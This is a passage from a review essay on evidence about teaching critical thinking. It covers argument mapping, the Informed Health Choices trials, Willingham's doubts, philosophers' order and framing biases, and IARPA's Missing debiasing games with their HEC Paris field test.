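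The study doesn't show that the maps caused the gains. The seminar students spent at least ten hours a week on argument analysis, with individual feedback, and the controls had no comparable training. The same time spent analysing arguments in prose might have worked as well, as Cullen and colleagues acknowledge. No one tested the students months later. The controls, most of whom were paid $20 for taking part, may also have tried less hard on the second test than the seminar students, who had just finished a demanding course on the same skill.

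Measured gains depend heavily on the choice of test. Most earlier studies of argument mapping used the California Critical Thinking Skills Test. Cullen and colleagues report that when students in other studies took both that test and the LSAT, their gains on the LSAT were only a third as large. Nobody knows exactly why, but the two versions of the California test share some identical or barely altered questions, so a student who takes both versions gets direct practice. Abrami's team counted the California test among its standardized measures, so some of the 0.30 effect it reported may come from familiarity with the questions.

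### The Informed Health Choices trials

Health researchers in Uganda, Kenya, Rwanda and Norway developed a much shorter course, Informed Health Choices. It teaches children to judge claims about treatments, meaning anything people do to stay healthy or get better. Children learn, for example, that a treatment is not safe just because many people use it, that one person's recovery is weak evidence that a treatment works, and that a fair comparison needs similar groups.

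*Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention* (Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in central Uganda. The researchers recruited 120 schools from a random sample and randomly assigned half to the lessons. Assigning whole schools keeps trained children from sharing the ideas with controls in the next classroom. Teachers in the trained schools attended a two-day workshop, then taught nine 80-minute lessons to children aged about 10 to 12, using a comic book and exercises. The control schools carried on as usual. At the end of the term and again a year later, the children answered 24 multiple-choice questions, two on each of twelve concepts. They needed 13 right answers to pass.

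The team later wrote a course for secondary schools. It has ten 40-minute lessons and an 18-question test on nine concepts, with a pass mark of nine. *Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year* (Chesire, Mugisha and colleagues, 2024) combines three randomized trials of the course in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda, covering 244 schools and 11,344 students.

| | Passed, trained schools | Passed, control schools |
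|---|---|---|
| Primary, end of term | 69% | 27% |
| Primary, one year later | 80% | 51% |
| Secondary, end of term | 58% | 26% |
| Secondary, one year later | 53% | 29% |

These effects are large. A year after the lessons, the primary-school children were ahead by nearly one standard deviation in average score, and the secondary-school students by about 0.6. The evidence is also much better than most of what Abrami's team had, because the trials were randomized and the researchers followed up a year later. In the Ugandan part of the secondary-school results, 53 per cent of trained students passed after a year, compared with 33 per cent of controls (Ssenyonga, Oxman and colleagues, 2025, *One-year follow-up effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention*).

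In the secondary schools the effect faded somewhat. Chesire and colleagues put retention at 88 per cent, but they calculated this from the trained students' pass rates alone, after subtracting the passes expected from guessing. The controls improved a little over the year, so the adjusted gap between the groups shrank more, from 33 to 26 percentage points, leaving 77 per cent of the effect. In the primary schools the trained children's scores rose over the year, but the controls' scores rose more. Nsangi and colleagues considered practice on the first test, growing older and better reading as explanations and found none convincing.

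Many children missed the second test. In the primary trial, 62 per cent of pupils in the trained schools took it, compared with 45 per cent in the control schools, perhaps because teachers who had given the lessons were keener to organise it. In the worst case, where the missing control children would all have scored as well as the best trained ones, the gap in average scores would be 6 percentage points instead of 17. Weaker pupils are more likely to miss a test, so the true gap is probably larger than that. In the secondary trials about 27 per cent were missing from each group, which is less of a problem.

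The tests stayed close to the lessons. The same team designed the course, the test and the trials, and wrote two questions for every concept taught. The best clue to wider transfer in the primary trial comes from a concept the lessons left out, that one thing can follow another without being caused by it. In the trained schools 36 per cent of children got both questions on it right, against 27 per cent in the control schools. That gap of 9 points compares with 10 to 28 points on the concepts the teachers covered. The trained children may have worked out the idea from related concepts in the lessons, or they may have become more suspicious of claims about treatments. Their results in ordinary school examinations were about the same as the controls'.

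The secondary trials also tried to measure whether students used the lessons in daily life. A year later, the researchers picked ten students at random from each school and asked them to recall a health claim they had come across in the past week, what it was based on and how reliable it was. Among students who correctly identified the claim and its basis, 62 per cent of the trained group judged its reliability correctly, against 42 per cent of the controls. Of all the students asked, about 23 per cent of the trained group and 12 per cent of the controls identified the claim and its basis and judged its reliability correctly. This was a test of farther transfer than the multiple-choice questions because the claims came from the students' own lives, but it was still cued, since the form included a question about the claim's basis. The two groups gave much the same reasons for deciding whether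 to act on the claim.

Half of the teachers also said they had sometimes or often seen students relying on the unreliable claims that the lessons used as examples. Some students had apparently remembered the example but forgotten what was wrong with it. This side effect resembles the baseball example in Fong's training booklet.

### Willingham's argument and the replies to it

In his *American Educator* column *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?* (2020), the psychologist Daniel Willingham doubts that schools can teach critical thinking as a general skill. He accepts that students can learn particular skills, such as telling a correlation from an experiment in psychology. But he points out that most evaluations of general programmes test students on the same kind of task they trained on, and that where researchers did test for transfer, they found either no gains or modest, short-lived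 ones.

Willingham gives two main reasons. First, people who understand a rule such as the law of large numbers often fail to notice when it applies. Second, general advice is often useless without knowledge of the subject. Everyone can learn that a control group should resemble the treated group, but the groups will differ in countless ways, and deciding which differences matter in an experiment on learning requires knowing what affects learning. Similarly, he writes, the rule "look for hidden assumptions" is little help with an opinion piece about the war in Afghanistan to someone who knows hardly anything about that war. Knowledge also saves mental effort. An experienced chess player sees a castled king and its pawns as one unit and has attention left for the next move. Even experts lose much of their skill just outside their field. Neurologists, for instance, are not good at diagnosing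 heart cases.

Willingham concludes that we are unsure whether general thinking skills exist, and "quite sure there's no proven way to teach them directly". He recommends that schools decide what good thinking looks like in each subject, teach those skills explicitly along with the facts they require, put them in a sensible order, and revisit the most important ones over three to five years.

Abrami's results partly fit Willingham's view that thinking skills are tied to particular subjects. Students gained more on tests about the course's subject than on general ones, even when both were standardized. But they also gained on the general tests, and courses that taught only general principles did about as well as those that taught them through a subject. If thinking skills belonged entirely to their subjects, a course without a subject should have produced no gains. Willingham could answer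 that a general test at the end of a general course is the kind of test he criticizes, and he would probably be right about many of the 341 comparisons.

That answer works less well against the Princeton seminar, whose students practised on philosophy and improved on LSAT questions about other things. Willingham allows that people learn to see the connection after a great deal of varied practice, and the seminar gave them about 120 hours of it. So the result counts more against his claim that nobody has a proven method than against his account of how thinking works. The LSAT also avoids his second problem by design, because each passage contains nearly all the information needed to answer the question. Someone who gets better at LSAT passages may still be unable to tell whether an argument about an unfamiliar field leaves out the most important fact.

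Philosophers who defend general skills, such as Robert Ennis and Harvey Siegel, accept that knowledge matters and that thinking is always about something, but they argue that this doesn't rule out skills carrying over from one subject to another. For example, a hasty generalization is the same mistake in history as in medicine. This seems right, and Willingham agrees that such principles exist, but he disagrees about what happens when people meet them in a new setting. The Ugandan and East African trials are relevant here because the children had little medical knowledge to draw on and learned general principles of evidence through examples from a single area. A year later, they could apply the principles to new health claims. But in the diary exercise, where they had to find the claim and its basis themselves, more than three-quarters of them failed at some step.

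Both sides could use better teaching methods to make skills transfer and last. Willingham recommends having students compare solved problems, the method that helped people with the tumour puzzle. Business students who compared two negotiation stories with the same structure were more likely to use the solution on a new problem two weeks later than students who had only read the stories. He also recommends explaining what each step of a method is for. If Nicola can paint a house in 14 hours and Carole in 8, they finish 1/14 + 1/8 of it per hour and need about 5.1 hours together. If a quarter of the house is already painted, students who learned a fixed recipe get stuck, while those who know that the sum is the share of the job done per hour can see that the remaining three-quarters will take about 3.8 hours.

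There is less evidence on how to make the skills last. *The effects of teaching strategies on learning to think critically* (2024), by Chesire and colleagues on the Informed Health Choices team, covered 326 systematic reviews, of which only 21 looked at retention. Of the 37 teaching methods most relevant to critical thinking, two improved retention: having students practise on test questions and drawing their attention to the important points.

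## Philosophy students and professional philosophers

A philosophy degree gives students several years of practice at analyzing arguments, far more than any critical-thinking course. Philosophy is also the long-established subject most like conceptual alignment research, since philosophers argue for decades about questions that no experiment settles and seldom learn who was right. Some researchers have compared philosophy majors with other students on reasoning tests, and others have tested whether irrelevant factors sway professional philosophers' judgments.

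### Philosophy majors on reasoning tests

American philosophy majors have done unusually well on graduate admission tests since at least the 1980s, and their departments advertise this. Prinzing and Vazquez (2024), in *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that it was not enough to tell whether philosophy was the cause. They also tested students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course with a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have wrong answers that come quickly to mind. For example, if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, how long do 100 machines need to make 100 widgets? Many people answer 100 minutes, but the correct answer is 5. The students scored far above the general population, which a week of philosophy is very unlikely to explain.

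Prinzing and Vazquez (2025), in *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, then turned to a much larger dataset of 649,511 students at 804 American colleges, including 4,843 philosophy majors. The students filled in surveys at the start of their first year and the end of their last. New students reported their scores on the SAT, the main American college entrance test. Those who graduated between 1994 and 2004 also reported their scores on the GRE and LSAT, the entrance tests for graduate and law school, if they had taken them. From 2010 on, students instead rated their own intellectual habits at entry and at graduation.

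Philosophy attracted students who were already strong. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on the verbal part of the SAT had 57 per cent higher odds of majoring in philosophy. Prinzing and Vazquez therefore adjusted the test results for SAT scores, and adjusted the self-ratings for the ratings students had given themselves at entry.

| Final-year measure | Advantage of philosophy majors (standard deviations) | Philosophy's rank |
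|---|---|---|
| GRE verbal | 0.48 | 1st of 57 majors |
| LSAT | 0.35 | 1st of 57 |
| GRE quantitative | not significant | 30th of 57 |
| Self-rated habits of mind | 0.24 | 1st of 62 |
| Self-rated openness to other people and views | 0.21 | 6th of 62 |

The first two effect sizes look larger than they would in most studies, apparently because Prinzing and Vazquez divided by the variation that remained after the SAT adjustment. The GRE advantage was 33 points, which equals 0.48 only if the standard deviation is about 69 points. The standard deviation among all test-takers was nearer 115. On that more usual scale, the advantage is about 0.3 on the GRE and 0.2 on the LSAT. That is no more than Abrami's team found for an average critical-thinking course, though here the comparison group had spent the same years studying other subjects.

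The case that philosophy caused the advantage depends on how well the SAT measures students' abilities at entry. Prinzing and Vazquez acknowledge that it has no section on logical reasoning. If students drawn to philosophy start out better at logic in ways the SAT doesn't measure, their higher LSAT scores will look like an effect of studying philosophy. The results from the first week of class suggest that they do have some head start. Students who find they are bad at philosophical argument can also switch majors, which leaves a stronger group behind.

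As a second method, the researchers estimated each student's probability of majoring in philosophy from SAT scores, family income, parents' education, political views and other background facts, then weighted the students so that philosophy majors and other students resembled each other. The results barely changed, but this method too can only correct for things the surveys recorded. The researchers also checked whether only the best philosophy majors take the GRE or LSAT, and found no sign of it. Students with high SAT scores were more likely to take the tests, and the difference was about the same for philosophy majors and others.

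The self-ratings are weaker evidence. Students reported how often in the past year they had, for example, supported their opinions with a logical argument or asked questions in class. Philosophy courses require both, so a higher rating may only reflect the coursework. On the other scale, students rated traits such as their openness to having their views challenged, which people may be poor judges of. Vazquez and Prinzing (2025), in a shorter article under the same title, add that the measures don't show whether graduates use their abilities to seek the truth or for personal gain. They also disclose that the American Philosophical Association funded the research.

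### Logic courses

Training in philosophy might be expected to show its effects first in formal logic, the part with the clearest right answers. In 1986, Cheng and her colleagues found a logic course with about 40 hours of teaching ineffective, but they measured reasoning with Wason's card puzzle, and critics have since questioned whether it is a valid measure. *Does studying logic improve logical reasoning?* (Attridge, Aberdein and Inglis, 2016) used a more refined test of abstract "if p, then q" reasoning with students on a formal logic course. Only those who had studied some logic before improved significantly.

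Attridge and colleagues concluded that logical thinking can be taught, given enough exposure. But the students who came back for more logic may have been the ones it suited. Either way, the beginners' result is discouraging, because logic courses teach abstract conditionals, and a test of them hardly requires far transfer.

Studying mathematics may change conditional reasoning without any lessons in logic. *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills* (Attridge and Inglis, 2013) followed students who took mathematics after compulsory schooling and compared them with students of English literature. The mathematics students' reasoning changed more. They came closer to treating "if p, then q" as a statement that doesn't apply when p is false, which is not how textbook logic treats it.

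### Order and framing effects in philosophers

Moral philosophers have studied the trolley problem for decades. In one version, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless you flip a switch to divert it to a side-track, where it will kill one. In another, the only way to stop it is to push a heavy man into its path. Most people would flip the switch but not push the man. The traditional justification for this difference is the doctrine of double effect, according to which it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good outcome than as a foreseen side effect.

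The order in which people read the two cases affects their verdicts. Those who read the push first condemn it and then tend to condemn the switch too, while those who read the switch first tend to accept it but still condemn the push. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) presented such pairs to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and non-academics, and found order effects of similar size in all three groups. Of the philosophers who read the push first, 73 per cent rated the two cases as morally equal, compared with 54 per cent of those who read the switch first.

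At the end, when everyone had read the same cases, they also asked whether people endorsed the doctrine itself. Schwitzgebel (2012, *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*) reports that 62 per cent of philosophers endorsed it after reading the switch first, and 46 per cent after reading the push first. The gap grew to 70 against 28 per cent when the order of a second pair of cases swayed answers in the same direction. Philosophers with a PhD and a speciality or competence in ethics were not much steadier, at 62 against 29 per cent.

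Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects for a second experiment in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. To encourage reflection, they made half of each group wait at least 15 seconds before answering and asked them to think of arguments on both sides and other ways to describe the case. These participants took about twice as long to answer as the others, but the order effects were no smaller.

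The same experiment tested framing, the influence of wording that leaves the facts unchanged. Some participants read about a disease that would kill 800 people. Programme A would save 200 of them, and programme B had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save nobody. Other participants read that 600 people would die under programme A, which is the same outcome. Among philosophers, 79 per cent chose programme B when the options were described in terms of deaths, compared with 32 per cent when they were described in terms of lives saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83 and 43 per cent.

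Schwitzgebel and Cushman also looked separately at philosophers who said they already knew these problems, had a stable opinion about them or were experts on them. None of these groups was less affected. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two trolley cases as equal when the switch case came first and 56 per cent when it came second, compared with 42 and 52 per cent of the other philosophers. There were only 99 ethicists, so their larger shift could be due to chance.

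The results rule out immunity to order and framing effects much more firmly than they rule out a modest benefit from philosophical training. Philosophers shifted somewhat less than other academics on the trolley cases and somewhat more on the disease problem, but neither difference was statistically significant. Schwitzgebel and Cushman calculated that they had a 95 per cent chance of detecting a difference on the trolley cases. With their coding of the data, however, that figure holds only if order affected non-philosophers' odds of rating the cases equal more than twice as strongly as it affected philosophers' odds.

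### Replications

Order effects on judgments about particular cases have replicated better than the order effect on principles. In the 2015 experiment, 59 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after reading the switch case first, and 62 per cent after reading it second, so the 2012 result did not recur. The researchers had changed the questionnaire in several ways, including omitting some of the earlier cases, and these changes may or may not explain the difference.

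In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) tested moral philosophers and laypeople for five framing effects in a preregistered experiment. In one scenario, a man can divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Some participants rated the claim that he should do something "which will result in the five swimmers being saved", while others rated a version saying that the fisherman would be killed. The difference in wording significantly affected laypeople's ratings but not philosophers'. The framing of the problem about the risky programme affected both groups.

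Across all five scenarios, the effect was slightly smaller in philosophers, but the difference was not significant. Horvath and Wiegmann still credited philosophers with a real advantage in the shark case. However, Wiegmann said in reply to a question from Schwitzgebel that correcting for multiple comparisons would make that result non-significant. Horvath and Wiegmann also found no sign that philosophers or laypeople judge an act differently depending on whether they imagine doing it or watching it, although other researchers had reported this bias in philosophers.

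### How both findings can hold

An LSAT question presents an argument, has a single right answer and is clearly a test of reasoning, whereas a philosopher reading the boxcar case gets no warning that the order of the cases may be affecting the verdict. Order also acts early, on the philosopher's first impression of the case, and someone skilled at argument can then defend that impression well, whichever way it fell. A philosopher who accepted the switch and rejected the push can cite the difference between means and side effects. One who rejected both can reply that one person dies to save five either way.

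Schwitzgebel thinks philosophers use their skill mostly to choose principles that rationalize judgments they have already made. The failed replication weakens this view, though Schwitzgebel and Cushman found a similar effect on another principle in 2015. In that study, half of the participants read a version in which the man falls through a trapdoor instead of being pushed. Among philosophers, 32 per cent of those who read the trapdoor version said that harming someone face to face is morally better than harming them at a distance, compared with 22 per cent of those who read the push version.

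Research on language points to a similar gap between having a skill and benefiting from it. Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* describes an experiment in which philosophers were better than psychology undergraduates at suppressing inferences that a word usually prompts but the context rules out. But the philosophers were no less prone to the comprehension error that this skill seems best suited to prevent.

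The two bodies of research also compare different people. Prinzing and Vazquez compared undergraduates with each other, while the 2015 experiment compared philosophers with people who mostly had PhDs in other subjects and might reason about as well as philosophers. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the 2012 experiment included non-academics.

### The expertise defence

Some philosophers are not worried by studies of laypeople's reactions to thought experiments. According to the "expertise defence", trained philosophers judge such cases better, as lawyers do with legal questions. In *Moral intuitions*, Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out that this defence requires philosophers' intuitions to differ from other people's and to be less influenced by irrelevant factors. The order and framing experiments are evidence against the second requirement. So is *Persistent bias in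 expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (Schulz, Cokely and Feltz, 2011), which measured expertise with a validated knowledge test rather than self-report and found that experts' judgments still varied with how extraverted they were.

Where training does change intuitions, students may just be learning the standard answers to particular cases, which would not transfer to new ones. Bartosz Maćkiewicz, Katarzyna Kuś and Witold Hensel at the University of Warsaw followed 226 philosophy undergraduates for three and a half years and asked for their judgments about well-known cases after each semester. According to Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions?* (2023), they concluded that the students' answers moved away from other people's because their teachers had taught them the standard interpretation of those cases.

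Defenders of philosophical expertise have better replies when they question whether framing and order effects are errors. The psychologist David Mandel argues that "200 people will be saved" naturally means at least 200, and "600 people will die" at least 600, which would make it sensible to prefer A in the first wording and B in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that the same pattern should then appear when people read a second problem with the opposite wording. Instead, answers to the second problem moved closer to an even split. Order effects could also be reasonable, since someone may learn something from the first case that bears on the next, but experts who already know both cases should have little left to learn.

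The philosopher Regina Rini found it odd that experts showed order effects at all. If you asked Peter Singer, who has written about global poverty for decades, whether rich people should give more to the poor, he would remember his answer rather than work it out afresh. She suggested that the philosophers who shifted may have been those without settled views, which would be harmless as long as they don't build theories on their intuitions. The 2015 experiment included the question about stable opinions partly to test this, and people who said their opinions were stable shifted just as much. Rini replied that professionals may be reluctant to call their opinions unstable in a questionnaire.

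Another fair objection is that none of the experiments tested the work philosophers publish. Participants in the reflection condition spent a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, whereas philosophers work on a paper for months and face referees who look for weak points. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that the order of the cases would sway someone who had published extensively on the trolley problem. However, referees can only catch a bias that they don't share. Michael Otsuka, a moral philosopher, discusses a well-known variant in which the side-track loops back towards the five. He suspects that his colleagues accept turning the trolley in this case partly because they first met it alongside the ordinary switch case. When he gave students the push case first, most of those willing to vote thought that turning the trolley in a looping case was wrong. In a preliminary look at published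 papers on the trolley problem, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no strong relationship between the order in which authors present the cases and the conclusions they reach.

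## Detective games built to reduce bias, and their field test

Philosophers get years of practice at arguing, but hardly anyone tells them when the order or wording of two cases has just swayed their judgment. In 2011 an American intelligence agency set out to fund training based on that kind of feedback. The resulting games lead players into particular errors and then show them which ones they made.

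### Why IARPA paid for games

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds speculative research for the US intelligence agencies, whose analysts have to draw conclusions from patchy evidence. Before the Iraq war, those analysts wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) opens with a presidential commission's finding that they were so sure of this that they tended to dismiss signs to the contrary.

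IARPA gave its reasons in a notice to possible contractors, which SAM Daily (2011) carried. The agency doubted that anyone could eliminate biases, but thought that awareness and more critical ways of thinking might reduce them. It also cited research in which "serious games", meaning video games made for teaching or therapy, had changed what people did outside the game. IARPA's *Sirius*, the programme's web page, names six biases that the agency thought affected all types of intelligence analysis:

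| Bias | What people do |
|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | favour evidence for what they already believe |
| Fundamental attribution error | explain someone's behaviour by character and overlook the situation |
| Bias blind spot | think themselves less biased than other people |
| Anchoring | give too much weight to the first number or idea they meet |
| Representativeness | judge how probable something is by how typical it looks, which can lead to base-rate neglect |
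| Projection | assume that others think and feel as they do |

IARPA spent heavily on the programme. One contract, for a team at Raytheon BBN Technologies, was worth $10.5 million, according to ATD's *Raytheon BBN Awarded $10.5 Million to Develop Game-Based Training Methods*. Several teams competed, and the agency dropped some of them during the programme.

Carey Morewedge, a psychologist on another team, recalls in the Charles Schwab podcast episode *Choiceology's Guide to Better Decisions* that the idea of reducing biases with video games sounded "absolutely crazy" to him, and that he told the agency the evidence for debiasing was thin. His team, which included the defence contractor Leidos and the small company Creative Technologies, made two games called *Missing*. The first, *The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, covers the first three biases in the table, and the second covers the other three.

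### One level of *Missing*

The player lives in Manhattan, next door to Terry Hughes, a sociable woman whom nobody has seen for days. Her brother Chris calls and asks the player to look around her flat. He then texts to ask for photographs of the three best clues and adds, "I hope nobody grabbed her," which gives the player the hypothesis that she was abducted.

In Charles Schwab's podcast, James Korris, the head of Creative Technologies, gives a tour of the flat. An overturned chair suggests a kidnapping. A list of Los Angeles restaurants and a gap in the row of suitcases suggest that Terry planned a trip. Symborski, Barton and colleagues (2014) explain in *Missing* that other objects, such as dry cleaning on a door knob, are neutral. The software records which objects the player examines and photographs. A player who sends Chris photos of the chair and a red smear on the refrigerator, but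 ignores the missing suitcase, has shown confirmation bias.

Next the building's superintendent shows the player a security video of Terry fidgeting in the lift and asks whether she seems like a nervous person. Players who say yes have committed the fundamental attribution error, because an old, creaking lift could make anyone nervous. The superintendent also mentions that Terry paid her rent late, and the player searches her office to find out whether her troubles are financial or romantic. An overdue electricity bill lies on the desk.

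The players learn that the game is about bias only in the "after-action review" that follows. Experts define the three biases in short videos. The players rate how biased their own decisions were and how they compare with the average player, which tests for the bias blind spot. They then get feedback on each decision, with advice such as considering a second explanation before searching. A true story follows, such as one about the analysts who were sure that Iraq had weapons.

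The review ends with practice problems on confirmation bias, and players learn at once whether they got them right. One type is the card puzzle. In another, a cake turned out well although the cook used margarine, honey and brown flour instead of the usual ingredients, and the player has to test whether the honey was responsible. It is better to replace only the honey with sugar, keeping the margarine and brown flour, than to bake another cake with honey, which is most people's first thought. If the cake is just as good with sugar, the honey didn't matter. In a third type, the player has to find out whether someone is an extravert, and learns to also ask questions that an introvert would say yes to.

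Two more episodes and reviews follow. The feedback is only as good as the designers' interpretation of each clue, and some of their interpretations are debatable. Korris counts a wet towel on the bathroom floor as a sign that nobody took Terry by force, but a player could easily read it as a sign of a struggle. In a story, the designers can settle such questions because they decided what happened to Terry.

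### Two laboratory experiments

Morewedge and colleagues tested each game, which took about an hour, against a 30-minute video that IARPA had commissioned about the same three biases. In the laboratory, participants took a test of all three biases, were randomly assigned to the game or the video, and took a second version immediately afterwards. They took a third version online, eight weeks later for the first game and twelve weeks later for the second. Scores ran from 0, for no biased answers, to 100.

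The researchers recruited people in Pittsburgh, most of whom had been to college, and paid them $30 for each of two parts, a laboratory session and a later online test. In the first experiment, 243 of the 278 recruits completed the laboratory session and 196 completed the online test. In the second, 238 of the 269 recruits completed the laboratory session and 192 completed the online test. About 30 per cent of recruits were therefore missing at the end. Some had played early prototypes or failed attention checks, and most of the rest did not answer the online test within a week. In every group, about four in five of those who finished the laboratory session also completed the online test, so dropout is unlikely to have favoured the game over the video.

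| Fall in average bias score | Straight after | Weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| First game | 46% | 35% (8 weeks) |
| Video on the same biases | 19% | 20% |
| Second game | 32% | 24% (12 weeks) |
| Video on the same biases | 26% | 19% |

The first game's effect was 1.68 standard deviations immediately after training and 1.11 two months later. Both are several times the average effect Abrami's team found for critical-thinking courses. But they are before-and-after gains, and neither experiment had an untrained group, so they include any practice effect. The researchers can only compare the effect of the game with that of the video.

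On that comparison, the first game did clearly better, both immediately and two months later. The second did better immediately after training, but the difference after three months fell just short of significance (p = 0.057). By then it was no better than the video on anchoring or representativeness, and its remaining advantage came from projection. Morewedge and colleagues suggest that the games did better because they gave feedback and practice. That is plausible, but the games also took twice as long as the video. In the first experiment, half of the players completed only one of the three levels, and there was no significant difference between them and those who played the whole game. If practice were the main cause, one would expect the other two levels to help.

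The follow-up also measured bias knowledge, the ability to recognise a bias from a description and tell it from other biases. Both groups in the first experiment began at about 35 out of 100. Straight after training, the video group scored 69 and the game group 59, even though the game group gave fewer biased answers. Learning to name a bias and learning to avoid it seem to be partly separate. Two months later, the two groups had about the same bias knowledge.

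### Test formats that the game had not taught

The best evidence of transfer in the laboratory comes from the questions on confirmation bias, which came in six formats. The game had taught only the cards, the cake and the questions about someone's personality. The other three were new to the players:

- In the number task, people learn that 2, 4, 6 obeys a hidden rule and try out other triplets to discover it. Those who guess "even numbers rising by two" tend to test only triplets that fit their guess, and so never find out that the rule is much broader.
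- In the profile task, people compare someone described in colourful detail with someone described blandly. They tend to judge the colourful person both more confident and more insecure, because they look for evidence of whichever trait the question mentions.
- In the covariation task, people judge whether two things go together, such as a symptom and a disease. They tend to look at the patients who have both and neglect the other combinations.

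Immediately after the game, bias had fallen by 0.79 standard deviations on the new formats and 0.78 on the taught ones. Two months later, the improvement was still 0.65 on the new formats but only 0.24 on the taught ones. After adjusting for starting scores, Morewedge and colleagues found no significant difference between the formats at two months, and concluded that the training had generalised.

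It would be surprising, though, if a lesson's effect lasted longer on tasks it never covered than on the ones it did. The players may have learned a general habit of looking for contrary evidence and forgotten the tricks specific to each taught task. Or part of the gain on the new formats may have come from seeing them for the third time.

The new formats were also closer to the training than they sound. All six are textbook measures of the same bias, and participants took the tests as part of a study that had just taught them about it. Even the online test came through a personal link from the same researchers, so participants could tell what it was for.

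### An outside test, and the rival games

Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and MITRE, a nonprofit that works for the government, ran a trial of the first game for IARPA, separate from the designers' own tests. They used questions written with the Educational Testing Service, which produces the SAT. Symborski and colleagues report that, among 112 students, those who played the game made 25 per cent fewer biased errors immediately afterwards, and again did better than those who watched a video. The students who returned eight weeks later had kept nearly all of their improvement.

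The outside team also tested 59 intelligence analysts, the group IARPA wanted the games for. The immediate result was about the same, at 27 per cent. But only 11 of the 29 analysts who had played the game and 10 of the 30 who had watched the video took the follow-up test, where the game was no longer significantly better than the video. By the 16/d² rule, groups of that size can reliably detect only a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations or more, so the result is very weak evidence about whether the game's advantage lasted among analysts.

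Other teams got broadly similar results. Dunbar, Miller and colleagues (2014) found that their game, MACBETH, beat a video when it taught the biases explicitly and people played it repeatedly (*Implicit and Explicit Training in the Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*). *Mitigating Cognitive Bias Through the Use of Serious Games* (2014) describes an experiment with 626 people, apparently by the same team. Repeated and longer play again beat the video, and people who played alone reduced their confirmation bias more than those who played with others. *Missing*, by contrast, beat the video after a single sitting.

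The designers of Heuristica, a 3D game, spent 18 months testing features such as rewards, real-time feedback and customisation. According to *Heuristica* (2013), they kept only those that improved learning without making the game less engaging. Some features may have passed these tests by luck, so the finished game needs a new test. *Effective Mitigation of Anchoring Bias, Projection Bias, and Representativeness Bias*, by Clegg, McKernan and colleagues, reports that another game did better than a video immediately and 12 weeks later, and that an independent group's tests confirmed the main result.

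IARPA chose two teams for the last phase of the programme, including the makers of *Missing*, according to Creative Technologies' *IARPA Selects CTI for Final Phase of Multi-Year Sirius Program*. By then it was fairly clear that such games can lower scores on bias tests for a few months, often by more than a video does. Nobody had yet tested whether players made better decisions when they were not answering a psychologist's questions.

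### Kahneman's doubt and the racing case

Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who founded the study of cognitive biases with Amos Tversky, doubted that debiasing training would carry over to everyday decisions. He thought that long training could at best teach people to reason more carefully when something prompts them to. "Unfortunately, the world doesn't provide cues," he said in a 2018 interview, which Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti (2024) quote in *Rewiring decision-making* as the standard view. If he was right, the players in Pittsburgh gave fewer biased answers because the test reminded them of the lesson, and they would go back to their old habits at work. Nisbett's group had already found some evidence against this view in their disguised telephone surveys, although the students surveyed mostly answered questions and did not have to make decisions.

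*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested this doubt at HEC Paris, a business school. The school offered students in three graduate programmes a free session with the first *Missing* game, saying that it could improve their "managerial decision-making ability". All but two of the 318 students signed up. Each chose a session within a 20-day period and played for 80 to 100 minutes.

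The students also had to solve a business case in one of their ordinary classes, though it was not on the syllabus. Different teachers ran the class and the game sessions, and nobody mentioned a connection. Some students had already played the game, and others were due to play it later. The researchers excluded 26 students who might have known the case, leaving 182 trained and 108 untrained.

In the case, each student runs a motor-racing team and must decide whether to enter a race. Winning would pay well and withdrawing would be expensive, but the team's engines sometimes fail and the day is unusually cold. The case is modelled on the January 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart on a cold morning. One chart shows the temperatures at which engines failed, and another, drawn to a different scale, shows the temperatures at races without a failure.

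Neither chart looks alarming on its own. Suppose the first shows seven engine failures, four in cold races and three in warm ones, which looks like a weak pattern at best. If the second shows 17 races without a failure, all of them warm, then engines failed in all four cold races but in only three of 20 warm ones. Students who want to race can stop after the first chart. Those who look for evidence against racing will find that the engine is almost certain to fail, and should withdraw.

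Most students chose to race. Among the untrained, 72.2 per cent did, compared with 58.8 per cent of the trained.

### 13 points, 19 per cent or 29 per cent?

Sellier and colleagues say that trained students were 29 per cent less likely to choose the worse option, which was to race. Their own figures give a smaller reduction of about 19 per cent. Of the untrained students, 72.2 per cent chose to race, compared with 58.8 per cent of the trained students, and (72.2 − 58.8)/72.2 = 0.186.

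Other ways of comparing the groups do not give 29 per cent either. Of the 108 untrained students, 78 raced and 30 withdrew, so their odds of racing were 78/30 = 2.6. Of the 182 trained students, 107 raced and 75 withdrew, so their odds were 1.43. The ratio of the two is 0.55, the figure the researchers report from their statistical model, which means that the odds of racing were 45 per cent lower for trained students. Trained students were also 48 per cent more likely to withdraw.

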